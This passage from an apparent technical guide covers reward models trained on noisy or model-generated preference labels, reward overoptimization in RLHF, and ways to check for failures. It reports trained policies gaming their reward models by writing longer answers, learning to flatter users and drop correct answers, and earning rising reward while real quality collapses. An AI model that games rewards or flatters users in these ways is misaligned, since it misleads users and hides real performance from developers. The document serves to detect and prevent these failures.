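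To test the prediction, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The highest true reward reached at each size closely followed a + b√log M, with an R-squared of 0.97 to 0.99. When noise, mostly on close pairs, changed 33.6% of the labels, R-squared was still about 0.95. A good fit shows only that the curve has the predicted shape, so noisy labels could still lower the reward throughout. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, without any reinforcement learning. Even so, a developer could train on several small clean sets, fit the same curve, and roughly forecast what full expert labelling would achieve.

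In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) found that noisy labels led to a worse policy after reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model on labels with 30% flipped at random and another without the flips, then used an independent reward model to score the resulting policies. With the clean reward model, the policy's quality improved throughout training. With the noisy one, quality fell late in training and the policy drifted further from its starting point. The final win rate was 74.3% with the clean reward model and 48.7% with the noisy one.

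Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested remedies for overoptimization with 25% of labels flipped. A stronger KL penalty stopped the decline in quality but left final quality significantly lower. Training five reward models with different random seeds worked better. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, and a KL penalty one twentieth as large was then enough to stop the decline. But all five models learned from the same labels, so they would probably share any systematic error in those labels.

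These experiments used a reward model as the ground truth, but human evaluators have seen the same decline. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), they found that a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had improved after 79 steps but become much worse by step 158, even though its reward-model score rose the whole time. A developer who tests only the final policy might blame the cheap labels for damage that stopping earlier would have prevented. It is fairer to compare each policy at its own best point, chosen on validation prompts.

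### What reward benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks such as RewardBench share this weakness because they measure accuracy on fixed pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor, predicts best-of-n results well, but for reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models. The paper also cites the variation in a reward model's scores across one policy's responses to a prompt, which accuracy does not measure. A reward model that ranks the responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores provides little for the policy to learn from.

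*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes on the same policy. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results on Arena-Hard, even after a correction for style. RewardBench scores generally tracked reward model quality, but a higher score did not reliably mean a better policy. The report gives more weight to how easily a policy can exploit each reward model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

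*R-Align* (2026) compared two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three reward benchmarks. It used each as the reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on general, science, programming and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

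A benchmark can rule out poor reward models with little compute, but choosing between two good ones requires briefly training a policy with each and checking the resulting policies.

### Signs of failure and how to check for them

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| Answers get longer as the reward rises | Record average length throughout training, and have people compare responses of similar length |
| The policy flatters users or agrees with their mistakes | Ask the same factual questions with and without a wrong guess from the user |
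| One category falls while the average rises | Report every category with its own margin |
| The judge comes from the same model family as the labeller | Compare its win rate with people's on a random sample |

People may want the detail in longer answers, so length alone isn't a failure, and the comparison at similar length matters for this reason. Before training the policy, the developer can also test the reward model on pairs in which the longer response is worse, as Duan and colleagues did.

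Flattery needs its own test because general evaluations can miss it, as they did before the GPT-4o update. If the starting policy gives up a correct answer on 5% of questions when the user suggests a wrong one, and the trained policy does so on 15%, training has taught the policy to agree with users more often. To check whether the reward model is the cause, the developer can have it score pairs of answers, one correct answer that contradicts the user and one wrong answer that agrees, and count how often the wrong answer scores higher.

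An average score can rise even when performance in one area falls sharply. Zhang and colleagues propose a method in which two reward models learn together, each choosing the pairs that fit it best for the other to train on. On UltraFeedback's original labels, the method raised the overall RewardBench score from 71.76 to 74.61, but accuracy on safety pairs fell from 68.71 to 56.29. A gain in reasoning more than offset that loss. The same can happen with policies. The Llama 3 policy that Duan and colleagues trained lost 11.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, although its average over eight benchmarks rose.

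Checking accuracy within each category takes more test pairs than checking it overall. With 150 pairs in a category, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the developer could detect only a large fall. Checking many categories also produces false alarms. If ten independent categories each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%, so the developer should confirm a suspicious fall on new pairs.

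A policy trained on one model's labels learns that model's preferences. A judge from the same model family may share those preferences and favour the policy for them, so the win rate can rise even if people see no improvement. Kohli found that models from different companies share many errors, so a judge from another family gives a useful second opinion but not an independent one. The 400 human judgements in the worked example allow a direct check. If the judge overstates the win rate by 6 points for the policy trained on labels from a model in its own family, but by only 1 point for a policy trained on human labels, the 5-point difference probably comes from preferences the judge shares with the labelling model.
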